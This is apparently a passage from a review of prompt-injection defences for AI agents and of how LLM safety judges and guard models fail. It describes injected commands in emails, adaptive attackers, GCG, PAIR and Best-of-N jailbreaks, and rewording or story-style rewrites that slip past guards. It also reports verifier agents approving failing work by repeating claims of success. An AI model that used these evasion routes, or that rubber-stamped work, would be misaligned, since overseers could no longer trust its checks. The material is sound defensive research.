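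The CausalArmor defence was tested on AgentDojo, a simulation of banking, travel, Slack and office tasks with 629 injection tasks. With an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, it reduced the success rates of three styles of attack from 32%, 12% and 7% to at most 0.62%. Ordinary tasks took about 30% longer. The success rate on those tasks rose from 54% to 56% for this model, but fell by six or seven percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro.

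The paper also derives an upper bound on the chance that an attack succeeds during a task of T steps:

P(attack succeeds) ≤ T × M × exp(−(β + γ))

M is the number of malicious actions available. β is the agent's preference for the authorised action over any malicious one after the sanitised segments are removed from the context, measured as a gap in log probability. γ is the amount the sanitised segments add to this gap. Together they limit the probability of each malicious action at each step, and the bound adds up these probabilities.

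The bound is useful only if both gaps are positive and their sum is fairly large. With ten steps and five malicious actions, β + γ must exceed 3.9 for the bound to fall below 100% and reach about 8.5 for it to fall to 1%. Kim and colleagues show that sanitising restores the influence of the user's request, but they don't measure γ for every malicious action. The bound also assumes that the software has found the injection, so it can't show that the removal test is reliable. If the test misses both emails in the example above, they stay in the context and nothing guarantees that the agent prefers the authorised action.

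The strongest attacker in the paper's experiments comes from DoomArena, a test with 115 retail customer-service tasks. A language model reads the conversation and rewrites the product catalogue to match, sometimes deleting information the agent needs. These attacks succeeded 89% of the time against an undefended Gemini 3 Pro and 3.65% against CausalArmor. This attacker adapts to the conversation, but the paper reports no attacker that repeatedly searches for text that defeats the removal test.

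Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could spread an instruction over several segments. They consider this difficult in practice because an attack usually needs one decisive command, and the influence was concentrated in that command in the multi-step attacks they examined. This is reasonable evidence about splitting an instruction, but an attacker could more easily duplicate it, since every copy can be a complete command. Kim and colleagues suggest testing groups of segments in future work. They also recommend keeping the identity of the smaller model secret, because attackers could otherwise practise against it.

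### Weakening all the untrusted text at once

When the agent proposes an action, AttriGuard uses a second model to rewrite all the untrusted text, instead of testing each segment separately. The rewrite keeps the facts but removes much of the text's force as an instruction. It turns computer-readable structures into prose and commands into reports. For example, "Forward the contract to this address" might become "The text states that the contract should be forwarded to this address". A stricter setting also weakens any reasons for acting that appear in the text.

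The same agent then chooses its next action again, with its earlier actions unchanged but the weakened text in place of the original. If it proposes the same tool with the same details, the action goes ahead. If it proposes the same tool with different details, a judge decides whether the action still fits the user's task. If it doesn't propose that tool again, the software blocks the action and reminds the agent of the task.

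Rewriting should handle the two emails better than single removals do, because it weakens both copies. It also lets the agent keep information it needs, such as the address in an email the user wants answered. But the result depends on how thoroughly the model rewrites the text. In a test with GPT-4.1-mini, attacks succeeded 12% of the time when the rewriting only converted structures into prose, and never when it also turned commands into reports.

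He et al. tested AttriGuard with four models on AgentDojo and a second benchmark. On AgentDojo they used 882 combinations of user task and attack, excluding 62 that fell outside the defence's aims. None of the four kinds of fixed attack succeeded against AttriGuard. With the defence, the agent completed 67% of ordinary tasks on Gemini 2.5 Flash, up from 58% without it, and 54% on Llama 3.3 70B, down from 60%. Most of the false alarms seem to come from long tasks, where the agent's choices can differ between the two runs for harmless reasons. The average running time under attack roughly tripled.

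The researchers then gave an automated attacker a description of the defence, feedback on which actions it had blocked, and 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. MELON, a defence that had stopped every fixed attack on these cases with Gemini, now failed in 82% of them. AttriGuard failed in four cases with Gemini (6.6%) and six with Llama (9.8%). Raising the limit to 500 attempts with Gemini produced no more failures. This test is much harder than the one CausalArmor faced, but the sample is small, and four failures in 61 cases are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 16%.

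In all the failures, the attacker's goal was to make the agent visit a particular website. The attacker eventually dropped the command and only mentioned that more information was available there. An agent gathering information might reasonably follow such a hint, so the action survived the rewriting. He et al. argue that the attribution wasn't wrong in these cases because the visit could plausibly serve the user's task. From the user's point of view, though, the attack still succeeded.

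### Recording origin instead of inferring it

The software around an agent can label each piece of text with its source when it arrives and keep the label, so that no model has to infer the origin later. CausalArmor already relies on such labelling to some extent, since it can only compare the user's request with untrusted segments if the software has kept them apart.

Some systems go further and use the recorded origin to restrict what the agent can do. He et al. describe two: CaMeL, which plans the agent's actions before reading any outside data, and the f-secure system, which uses trust labels and a monitor to keep untrusted data from influencing the plan. Duplicating an instruction doesn't help an attacker here because every copy has the same untrusted label. Separate software enforces the labels, so the protection doesn't depend on the model following them, which the work on role confusion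 suggests it often won't.

The restrictions make agents less useful. In He and colleagues' tests, CaMeL stopped every fixed attack, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash it completed only 38% of ordinary tasks. It also took an average of 165 seconds per task under attack, compared with 11 seconds without a defence. These results come from the developers of a competing system, but an agent that must plan before reading anything will struggle when its next step depends on what it reads.

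A recorded origin can also be wrong or incomplete. If a user copies a malicious email into a request, the software will label the attacker's words as the user's. If a model summarises a trusted document together with an untrusted web page, the summary has two origins, and labelling all of it untrusted may block legitimate actions. *Beyond the Document* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) describes a file format that delivers a report together with its evidence and signed records of its sources. The paper notes that an author's declaration of something's origin doesn't verify how it was produced, and that a signature doesn't make the contents true.

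An accurate record shows only what the model had available. A research assistant's log can show that it retrieved a medicine leaflet before answering a question about dosage, but a judge still has to decide whether the leaflet supports the dose in the answer. Likewise, a record that an agent read two emails before forwarding a contract doesn't show whether either email caused it to forward the contract.

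The record is least informative when the user has told the agent to follow instructions in a document. In one AgentDojo task that Kim and colleagues discuss, a user asks a banking agent to read a landlord's notice and follow it precisely. The notice includes a rent increase, which the agent should add to the scheduled payment, but an attacker has also inserted an instruction to transfer money elsewhere. Both instructions have the same recorded origin because they come from the same file. To tell them apart, the check has to assess what the agent would do under each one and whether the user would have agreed to it.

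## How correct reading still ends in a wrong score

A judge can know who wrote every sentence and which source supports it, and still return the wrong verdict. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, separate reading a text from applying a policy to it. In their notation, a judge's verdict on a text x under a policy s is

f(x | s) = g(h(x), s)

The reading step, h, identifies the kind of harm the text concerns and how severe it is, and g applies the policy to the result. For example, the sentence "women have historically been discriminated against" falls into the policy's violence and hate category, but the policy counts it as safe because it is neutral information and so has low severity. A judge could get the category and severity right and still call the sentence unsafe by misapplying the policy.

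If the judge returns a number, the check can also go wrong because the number doesn't match how often such outputs are harmful, or because the operator chose the threshold using outputs unlike the ones the check now receives.

### Unclear policies and judges that keep their own

The medication policy blocks any dose the leaflet doesn't support. Suppose an answer suggests half a tablet to someone who feels drowsy after a whole one. The leaflet allows one or two tablets, so half a tablet exceeds no limit but isn't a dose the leaflet mentions. One judge may pass the answer and another may flag it without either misreading anything. Neither verdict is correct or incorrect until the operator decides what "support" means.

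In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) built a test for judges that compare long outputs with rubrics (here, single written requirements). They removed about 6% of the rubrics as ambiguous or impossible to verify, such as a demand for the "most up-to-date" information with no date or source to measure it against. Two groups of people then labelled the remaining cases independently and still disagreed on almost 10% of them. An operator can't remove ambiguous cases from live traffic, so ambiguity probably causes more errors in use than in this test.

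When a criterion is unclear, the choice of judge determines what it means in practice. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) studied Garak in *When Scanners Lie*. Garak is an open-source program that attacks a language model in many ways and reports how often each attack succeeds. Its built-in evaluators determine what counts as a success, and 82% of them are fixed rules such as keyword searches. The researchers collected about 23,000 responses from three models and scored them first with Garak's evaluators and then with a judge built on Grok 4.1.

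The two evaluators scored the same responses, but they disagreed on more than 5% of them in 22 of the 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six. The disagreement rate was 97% for a category called "misleading" and 1.3% for one called "continuation". A developer who switched evaluators could therefore report a very different success rate for a model that hadn't changed.

Disagreement doesn't show which evaluator is wrong, so Erez and colleagues used a third model, GPT-5.2, as a reference. In the 22 unstable categories, the Grok judge matched the reference on 89% of responses and Garak's built-in evaluators matched it on 72%. Garak's evaluators did better in four categories, so replacing all of them would have made some results worse. These accuracies are estimates, since GPT-5.2 agreed with a human annotator on 93% of 200 responses, and a reference model's verdicts may be biased towards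 those of other models over those of fixed rules. For attacks meant to draw a model into controversial topics, no evaluator matched the reference on more than 63% of responses. Erez and colleagues suggest that when every evaluator does badly, the definition of success may be ambiguous.

A clear policy may not help if the judge has learned a different one in training. Alloula and colleagues tested 13 judges by changing the policy and leaving the text alone. They measured the share of N verdicts that changed between the original policy s and the new policy s′:

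Steer = (1/N) × (number of texts x for which f(x | s′) ≠ f(x | s))

For example, an operator in a country that restricts alcohol might add a rule that any request about alcohol is unsafe. A judge that follows the policy should then flag a question about wine. The judges broadly failed to adjust to such changes and kept to the boundary they had learned. Earlier work cited in the paper found that some judges could follow a simple change from a strict definition to a lenient one, but it tested only four judges.

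The judges were better at using new facts. When the researchers added explanations of recent slang and events to 194 English prompts, the average F1 score rose by 0.06, and irrelevant explanations did no noticeable harm. The tests mostly concerned users' requests, but Alloula and colleagues report the same pattern for responses.

A judge's tendency to rely on prior knowledge over the text in its input matters most to operators whose policy is unusual. For example, if a judge has learned that doctors sometimes prescribe larger doses of a painkiller, it may pass a dose above the leaflet's limit, even though the leaflet is in its input.

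### Style

Judges also respond to features of a text that are irrelevant to the policy. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 model responses, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as bullet points, as formal news and as a story. New human labels for the rewritten versions agreed with the original labels in 99–100% of cases, so the rewriting had changed the style but not the harm.

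The story style had the largest effect. The table converts the paper's rates for the original and story versions into counts out of 50.

| Judge | Harmful responses missed, original | Harmful responses missed, story | Safe responses flagged, original | Safe responses flagged, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 6 | 18 | 11 | 7 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 | 35 | 5 | 2 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
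| Llama Guard 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 9 |

The first three judges became more lenient towards both safe and harmful text. The HarmBench classifier missed three times as many harmful responses as before, yet its accuracy fell only from 83% to 75%, partly because it also raised fewer false alarms. Llama Guard 3 became slightly stricter. In a sample this small, a difference of one or two responses could easily be chance, but twelve extra misses are unlikely to be. Bullet points made every judge slightly more accurate. The news style doubled the HarmBench classifier's misses but hardly affected WildGuard.

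Nobody designed these rewrites to deceive a judge. An assistant might make the same change in style because a user asked for a bedtime story or because its developer updated the model. The rewrites changed the style of the whole text, whereas the apologies that misled WildGuard affected only one sentence.

A single word can also have a large effect on the score. In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues gave guard classifiers two user messages that made no request, a single space and the word "unsafe". With "unsafe" in place of the space, Llama Guard's probability that the message was safe fell from 75.5% to 18.2%, and Llama Guard 3's fell from 90.5% to 53.1%.

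### Scores that don't match the frequency of harm

A judge is well calibrated if the probabilities it returns match what happens, so that about 90% of its verdicts are right when it reports 90% confidence. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers sort the verdicts into bins by confidence and average the gap between accuracy and confidence across the bins:

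ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

where n_m is the number of verdicts in bin m and N is the total. Suppose a judge gives 80 verdicts with 95% confidence and 68 of them (85%) are right. It gives another 20 with 60% confidence and 12 of them (60%) are right. The gap is 10 points for the first group and nothing for the second, so the ECE is 0.8 × 10 = 8%.

Liu and colleagues measured the calibration of nine guard models on 12 datasets in 2024. Average calibration errors on model responses ranged from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0% for one version of the HarmBench classifier, and the paper treats anything above 10% as poor. The guards tended to be overconfident, and several gave most of their predictions a confidence above 90%. Newer guards may do better. Poor calibration is easy to overlook because a badly calibrated guard can still have a high F1 score.

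Overconfidence matters when software uses the score for more than a yes-or-no verdict. For example, an operator might send an output to a human reviewer whenever the judge's confidence is below 80%. If that confidence is almost always above 90%, even when the judge is wrong, the reviewer will see few of its mistakes.

Calibration also depends on which model wrote the text. Llama Guard's calibration error was 10.5% on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on responses from Solar. Liu and colleagues suggest that guards trained on a single model's responses generalise less well. Llama Guard was trained on responses from internal versions of Llama, which fits this explanation.

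A common repair is temperature scaling, which divides the judge's raw scores for each label by a constant T before turning them into a probability:

p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe / T) / (exp(z_unsafe / T) + exp(z_safe / T))

A T above 1 moves every probability towards 50%. In the study, this reduced Llama Guard's average error on responses from 22.7% to 19.4% but raised MD-Judge's from 11.4% to 14.5%. The researchers fitted T on one small dataset and applied it to the others, as an operator without labelled examples from its own traffic would have to do.

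Temperature scaling never changes the order of the scores, and it leaves every verdict the same if the threshold is 50%. With any other threshold, some verdicts can change. At T = 2, for example, a probability of 85% becomes about 70%. A check that blocks at 80% would have stopped this output before scaling but would release it afterwards, unless the operator also lowers the threshold.

A score can also be well calibrated on a test set and misleading in use, because harmful outputs are usually much rarer in real traffic. Suppose half of the test outputs are unsafe, and a score of 0.9 correctly means a 90% chance of harm, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 1% of real outputs are unsafe, and safe and unsafe outputs otherwise look the same as in the test, the odds become

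9 × (1/99) = 1/11

so a score of 0.9 now means a chance of about 8%. The judge reads exactly as well as before. An operator who treats the score as a 90% chance of harm will still be wrong about most of the outputs that receive it.

### What a threshold can and can't fix

Suppose the medication check's judge scores three draft answers.

- Answer A recommends four tablets at once. It is unsafe and scores 0.9.
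- Answer B recommends two tablets every four hours, which breaks the daily limit. It is unsafe and scores 0.4 because nothing in it looks alarming.
- Answer C says never to take four tablets at once. It is safe but scores 0.6 because it mentions the forbidden dose.

| Threshold | A (unsafe, 0.9) | B (unsafe, 0.4) | C (safe, 0.6) | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | One false alarm |
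| 0.5 | Blocked | Released | Blocked | One false safe verdict and one false alarm |
| 0.7 | Blocked | Released | Released | One false safe verdict |

Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 removes the false alarm on C but releases B. No threshold classifies all three correctly, because any threshold low enough to stop B also stops C. If B had scored 0.7, a threshold of 0.65 would have separated the unsafe answers from the safe one.

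The AUROC for these answers depends on two pairs, each with one unsafe and one safe answer. The judge correctly ranks A above C but incorrectly ranks B below C, so the AUROC is 0.5, the same as a judge would average by guessing.

Distribution shift can damage the threshold or the ranking, and each needs a different fix. Suppose a developer finds that unsafe answers in plain prose always score at least 0.7 and safe ones at most 0.5, and sets the threshold at 0.6. The assistant then starts writing stories, and every score falls by 0.2. Unsafe answers now score as low as 0.5, so some of them pass. The ranking is still perfect, and a new threshold of 0.4 would solve the problem for stories. But the developer needs labelled stories to find that threshold, and a check that handles both styles would have to detect the style of each answer and apply the matching threshold. If the stories had also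 changed the order of the scores, moving the threshold would only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other.

### Judges on the outputs of attacked models

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests judges under conditions that differ from their usual validation sets in several ways at once. Attacks can distort a model's output, each model has its own writing style, and some kinds of harm are harder to recognise than others. Propaganda, for example, may be harder to spot than explicit violence.

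The researchers drew 100 harmful requests at random from HarmBench, a standard collection of 400, and put them to four open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters: two sizes of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B. They used five methods of attack:

- Direct prompting sends the request unchanged, several times.
- GCG adds a string of characters to the request, adjusted step by step to make the model more likely to begin by agreeing.
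- GCG-REINFORCE does the same but also uses a judge's verdicts to guide the search.
- PAIR has another language model rewrite the request repeatedly in response to the target's answers.
- Best-of-N makes random changes to the characters in the request, up to 10,000 times, and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful.

A judge called StrongREJECT then scored every response, and people labelled only the ones it had flagged as harmful. They used a five-point scale from outright refusal to full compliance and counted level 3 (partial compliance) and above as harmful. Instructions that wouldn't work still counted as harmful if the model had tried to comply. Outside labellers first had to pass a short test. The researchers reviewed 90 of their labels and agreed with 95% of them on whether the response was harmful.

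The paper gives the total number of labelled responses as 6,642 in most places but 6,442 in one. The larger number is right, because the researchers labelled 2,370 responses and outside labellers did another 4,272. The 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless responses also add up to 6,642. The paper prints the percentages for these two groups the wrong way round. The harmful responses are 22% of the total, so people judged more than three-quarters of the labelled responses harmless, although StrongREJECT had flagged every one of them.

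The researchers compared the human labels with the verdicts of four other judges: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. The main comparison used 2,746 responses, half of them harmful for each model and attack, so guessing would be right half the time. Average accuracy was only a little better, at 53% or 57% (the paper gives both figures). With direct prompting, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses and 58% of the larger Gemma model's. Judges could therefore do badly even without an elaborate attack, and responses to the same attack could be easier or harder to judge depending on which model wrote them.

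A different threshold would not have helped much. On Llama 3.1 8B's responses, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 for GCG. At 0.48, a harmful response scores higher than a harmless one slightly less than half the time, much as in the example with the three answers.

Combining the judges didn't solve the problem either. Averaging their scores produced no clear correlation with the human ratings. The researchers also measured agreement among the judges with a score of

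S = 1 − H(p)

where p is the share of judges that call a response harmful and H is the binary entropy, which is highest when the judges are evenly split. With four judges, S is 1 when they all agree, about 0.19 when one disagrees, and 0 when they split two against two. For several of the 100 requests the judges were almost unanimous but mostly wrong.

Another test measured each judge's accuracy on the responses that the other three had all misjudged. Three of the judges were right about 51%, 54% and 59% of responses overall, but only 23%, 17% and 30% of this subset. If their mistakes had been independent, their accuracy would have stayed roughly the same, so these judges were much more likely to be wrong when the other three were wrong.

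These results are easy to overstate because the first filter removed most of the easy cases. Most attacks fail, and the usual outcome is an obvious refusal, which is easy to judge. Suppose a judge reads 1,000 outputs, correctly passes 900 clear refusals, and is right on about 50 of the other 100. Its accuracy is about 95%, but a study that labelled only those 100 would report about 50%. Removing the easy cases lowers AUROC for the same reason. "Coin flip" therefore describes these judges' performance on responses that another judge had already flagged, which are much harder to judge than ordinary traffic.

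Because of the filter, the study also gives good evidence about false alarms but little about overall recall. If StrongREJECT missed a harmful response, nobody labelled it, so it can't count as a miss for any judge. The study shows how the other judges handle harmful responses that StrongREJECT caught, but a judge's recall over everything the models wrote could be higher or lower.

Some of the judges' apparent errors may come from a difference in policy. The human raters counted useless instructions as harmful if the model was trying to comply, while a judge trained to look for real capability to do harm would pass them. This probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement, since the judges also flagged many responses that the raters considered harmless.

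Safety evaluations usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of its responses, so an attack with thousands of attempts has thousands of chances to trigger a false alarm. In one comparison, the Best-of-N attack had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after the researchers accounted for false alarms. Someone who wants an unsafe output released can likewise keep trying until the judge wrongly labels one safe.

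The researchers also published a set of 41 requests on which the judges were more reliable, with an average accuracy of 70%. The set may help people compare attacks, but a live output check also has to handle other requests.

### Checking an agent's work against its requirements

Judges that check an agent's work often have clearer criteria, because somebody has written down what the agent should do. Peng and colleagues tested 18 models on 2,458 cases, each pairing one requirement with a research report or the record of a coding agent's session. The coding records averaged 49,400 tokens.

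The researchers found that leading models made two main kinds of mistake. In partial satisfaction, the judge accepts evidence for part of a requirement as though it met the whole, which leads to false safe verdicts. A judge in the medication check would do this if it passed an answer because the single dose was correct and ignored the daily total. In requirement expansion, the judge adds a condition that the requirement doesn't contain, which leads to false alarms. The medication judge would do this if it blocked a correct answer for not telling the user to see a doctor, which the policy doesn't require.

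In one example from the paper, a coding agent has hidden instructions never to reveal secret keys and never to mention this rule. When a user asks for a payment key, the agent refuses but explains that a strict rule forbids sharing it. The judge must check whether the agent avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. It decides that the agent did so because the agent protected the key, even though the agent revealed the rule.

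The best models were nevertheless about as accurate as people on requirements that the researchers had already screened for ambiguity. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 94.7% on research reports and GPT-5.4 scored 89.4% on coding records, using balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to met and unmet requirements. Human labellers scored 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels.

Whether a judge was strict or lenient depended on both the model and the task. GPT-5.4 tended to treat optional conditions as requirements when it judged coding, but it often accepted partial reasoning in research reports. Telling a judge to be stricter had unpredictable effects. On a smaller set of coding cases, a strict prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Asking about several requirements in one call saved computation, but on coding records every model that Peng and colleagues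 tested lost accuracy with four or five requirements per call, often by more than ten points.

*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested judges in a less favourable setting. It divides software and data tasks among three agents. A planner reads the full requirements, an executor edits the files after seeing only a short summary, and a verifier reads the requirements, inspects the work and approves or rejects it. The verifier can't run code, so it has to rely on the files and the executor's test logs. A fixed program then grades the result without using a language model.

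The researchers tried every way of assigning three models to the three roles, which gave 1,083 runs with both a verdict and a grade. The verifier approved 384 of the 778 submissions that failed the grader, a miss rate of 49.4%. That rate drops to 22.3% if runs with no verdict count as rejections. The verifier rejected 20 of the 305 submissions that passed, a false-alarm rate of 6.6%. The miss rate was about seven times the false-alarm rate. Because most submissions failed the grader, 57% of those the verifier approved were failures.

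| Verifier | Failing submissions approved | Passing submissions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 36% | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77% | 19% |

The instructions told verifiers to approve only if the work met every requirement, but many didn't look closely enough to know whether it did. Haiku often approved work without inspecting the evidence, and Gemini often repeated the executor's claim that the work was complete. These were small, inexpensive models that had to check a whole specification at once, which may explain much of the gap between these results and those of Peng and colleagues. Being able to run tests would probably also have helped.

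The grader might also be wrong, for example by rejecting a valid solution its author hadn't expected. On a subset of tasks whose graders had passed extra checks, the verifiers approved 38.7% of failing submissions, which is lower than 49.4% but still high. Grader errors are therefore unlikely to account for most of the problem.

In the same audit, three models judged 285 runs. They agreed fairly well when the prompt included the grader's verdict (a kappa of 0.74), but kappa fell to 0.07 when the researchers removed only that verdict. Most of the apparent agreement had come from copying it. A judge that sees an earlier verdict, or an agent's own claim of success, may simply repeat it.

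Poor verdicts can also make the work worse. In a separate comparison on 155 tasks, with Gemini 3 Flash in every role, removing the verifier raised the average score by 5.5 points. In one Django bug fix, the executor had a patch that would have improved its score, but the verifier's feedback called for an unnecessary safeguard, and adding it broke a passing test.

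## Why a second judge often misses the same outputs

An operator whose judge misses 10% of unsafe outputs might add a second judge and block anything that either one flags. If the second judge also misses 10%, and its misses are independent of the first judge's, both will miss only 10% of 10%, or 1%, of unsafe outputs. In practice, judges often fail on the same outputs, so the second one tends to help less.

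### How correlation changes the joint miss rate

The joint miss rate is the share of unsafe outputs that both judges miss. It depends on their separate miss rates, m₁ and m₂, and on the correlation ρ between their misses:

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

Suppose two judges each miss 10% of unsafe outputs, or 100 in every 1,000. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the joint miss rate is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.055, so 55 in every 1,000 get past both. Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the joint miss rate, from 1% when misses are uncorrelated to 1.9%.

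Two judges can miss the same outputs simply because some outputs are harder to judge than others. Suppose 900 of 1,000 unsafe medication answers recommend an obviously excessive single dose, and each judge misses 2% of them. The other 100 recommend doses that exceed the daily limit only when added together, and each judge misses 82% of those. Each judge then misses 100 answers. Even if their mistakes are unrelated within each group, both judges will miss about 68 answers, nearly all from the harder group. The joint miss rate is 6.8%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.64 between the judges' misses.

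A second judge also adds false alarms. If each judge flags 1% of safe outputs, together they can flag up to 2%. To get back to 1%, the operator has to raise the thresholds, which makes each judge miss more unsafe outputs. A fair test of a second judge therefore has to compare one judge with two at the same false-alarm rate.

### Checks that catch what the model already refuses

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) reports such a test on checks that read users' requests but not the model's outputs.

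The study took 647 harmful requests from three public collections and had a language model rewrite them so that each had an indirect, a direct and a blunt version. In the example given to the rewriting model, the indirect version asks how a character in a story might quietly exploit an elderly neighbour's finances. The direct version asks how to take an elderly woman's money unnoticed, and the blunt one demands a plan to rob her. Two people examined 100 of these sets and judged that all three versions asked for the same thing in 97% and 100% of them, respectively. They usually agreed on which version was indirect, but often disagreed with the intended order of the direct and blunt ones.

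Karne then sent every version eight times to Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. A request counted as answered if the model complied at least once. The model answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. It refused 344 requests in blunt form but answered them in a softer one. Two automated graders compared these answers with the original requests, and for 297 of the 344 (86%) both rated at least one answer harmful, which suggests that most of the softer requests were not mild enough to be safe to answer.

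Seven checks classified the same requests. Four were text guards, and the other three, two probes and Latent Guard, used Gemma's internal activations. Latent Guard compares a request's activations with those of known harmful and harmless requests. Karne set each check's threshold so that the check flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless messages from real users. The table shows each check's recall on the indirect requests and how many of the 344 softened requests it let through.

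| Check | Recall on requests the model refused | Recall on requests the model answered | Softened requests passed (of 344) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 261 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 321 |

Every check had higher recall on the requests the model refused than on those it answered. If the model's refusals count as a first check, these figures imply that its misses correlate with the second check's misses at about 0.5 for the attention probe, 0.3 for Qwen3Guard and less than 0.1 for gpt-oss-safeguard. The last figure makes gpt-oss-safeguard look more independent of the model than it was on the direct requests, where it caught 78% of those the model refused and only 39% of those it answered.

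The refused and answered requests in each row are different, so the model might have refused the more serious ones. Karne therefore split the indirect requests into eight categories of harm. The four text guards' pooled recall was higher on refused requests in all eight, although WildGuard alone did slightly better on answered requests about cyber attacks. The pattern also held for a second model, Qwen3 32B, except that gpt-oss-safeguard's recall on the indirect requests given to Qwen was almost equal for the two groups.

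### What stacking the checks achieved

Karne tested all 21 pairs of checks. The best pair was WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard.

| Arrangement | Harmless messages flagged | Softened requests passed (of 344) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard alone | 1% | 153 |
| Flag if either does, original thresholds | 1.8% | 108 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard alone, lower threshold | 1.8% | 116 |
| Flag if either does, higher thresholds | 1% | 163 |
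| Average of the two checks' rankings | 1% | 133 |
| Flag if any of the seven does, higher thresholds | 1% | 184 |

Adding the second check cuts the number of requests passed from 153 to 108, but lowering gpt-oss-safeguard's threshold cuts it almost as much, with the same number of false alarms and without running another model. With false alarms held at 1%, no pair did better than gpt-oss-safeguard alone when a flag from either check was enough. Averaging the two checks' rankings did better only for this pair, out of the 21.

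Karne attributes the poor results to a blind spot that the checks share, but this seems to be only part of the reason. At the original thresholds, about 79 requests would have got past the best pair if the checks' misses had been unrelated, instead of 108, so correlation made the pair substantially worse. At the higher thresholds, 149 would still have got through with unrelated misses, only four fewer than with gpt-oss-safeguard alone. Most of the benefit of a second check disappears because each check has to flag less to stay within the shared limit on false alarms. The correlation may also look smaller here than it is across all harmful requests, because the 344 requests were chosen for being hard for the model, like the hard group of medication answers.

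Karne's evidence suggests that the blind spot arises because the checks treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of requests when they were worded bluntly, but only 15% when the same requests were softened. Karne also calculated the average difference between Qwen3Guard's activations on blunt and indirect versions of requests, then added it to the guard's activations as it read indirect requests. The guard then flagged 100% of the answered requests, up from 26%, although the text hadn't changed. A random change of the same size had no effect, while a difference calculated from harmless requests raised the share to 96%. The guard therefore seems to react to bluntness itself, although this was one kind of intervention on one guard.

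### What carries over to output checks

The counts in these tables don't apply to output checks. A model can answer a euphemistic question in plain detail, and a judge that reads the answer can detect harm that the question only implied. The study's graders did this, but they also had the original request for comparison. A live check wouldn't have that request if the user sent only the softened version.

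Checks on answers could also rely partly on wording, as checks on questions do. Some answers are as indirect as the questions, like the chemistry riddle that exchange classifiers are meant to catch. Several judges also missed harmful responses more often after these were rewritten as stories.

Karne's way of measuring applies fully to a second judge, which adds nothing when it blocks an output that the first has already stopped. To find out what the second judge adds, an operator should measure its recall on the unsafe outputs that the first judge passed. In the opening example, that recall is 90% if the two judges' misses are unrelated and 45% if the misses have a correlation of 0.5.

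### Nine judges and two effective votes

A larger panel has the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports that nine frontier judges together provide about two effective votes. Gupta and Joshi (2026) cite this finding in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in the checks that supply training rewards.

Kohli had nine models from seven developers judge 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each model decided whether the second sentence in a pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled every pair, and their most common answer counted as correct. Kohli recorded a 1 for each error and a 0 for each correct answer, then calculated the correlation between the errors of every two judges. The average correlation over the 36 pairs of judges was 0.391.

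A formula from survey statistics turns this average into a number of votes. If k judges have errors with variance σ² and average correlation φ, the variance of their average error is

(σ²/k) × (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With n independent judges it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For Kohli's panel, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. The first five judges already provide 1.96. Adding more judges with the same average correlation cannot raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

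This number describes how much an average varies, so it doesn't say directly how accurate a majority vote will be. For that, Kohli simulated judges with the same individual error patterns but independent votes. Their majority would have been right about 94% of the time. The real panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. In three further tests, including one where the judges chose the better of two chatbot answers, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. (An operator would need labelled examples to know which judge that was.)

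Unanimous answers were also less reliable than they would have been if the judges had made errors independently. All nine judges gave the same answer for 319 pairs of sentences, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong, compared with an expected rate of about 0.02%.

Using judges from different companies didn't solve this. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60, while the two OpenAI models had a correlation of 0.44. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking for written reasoning raised the average correlation to 0.46.

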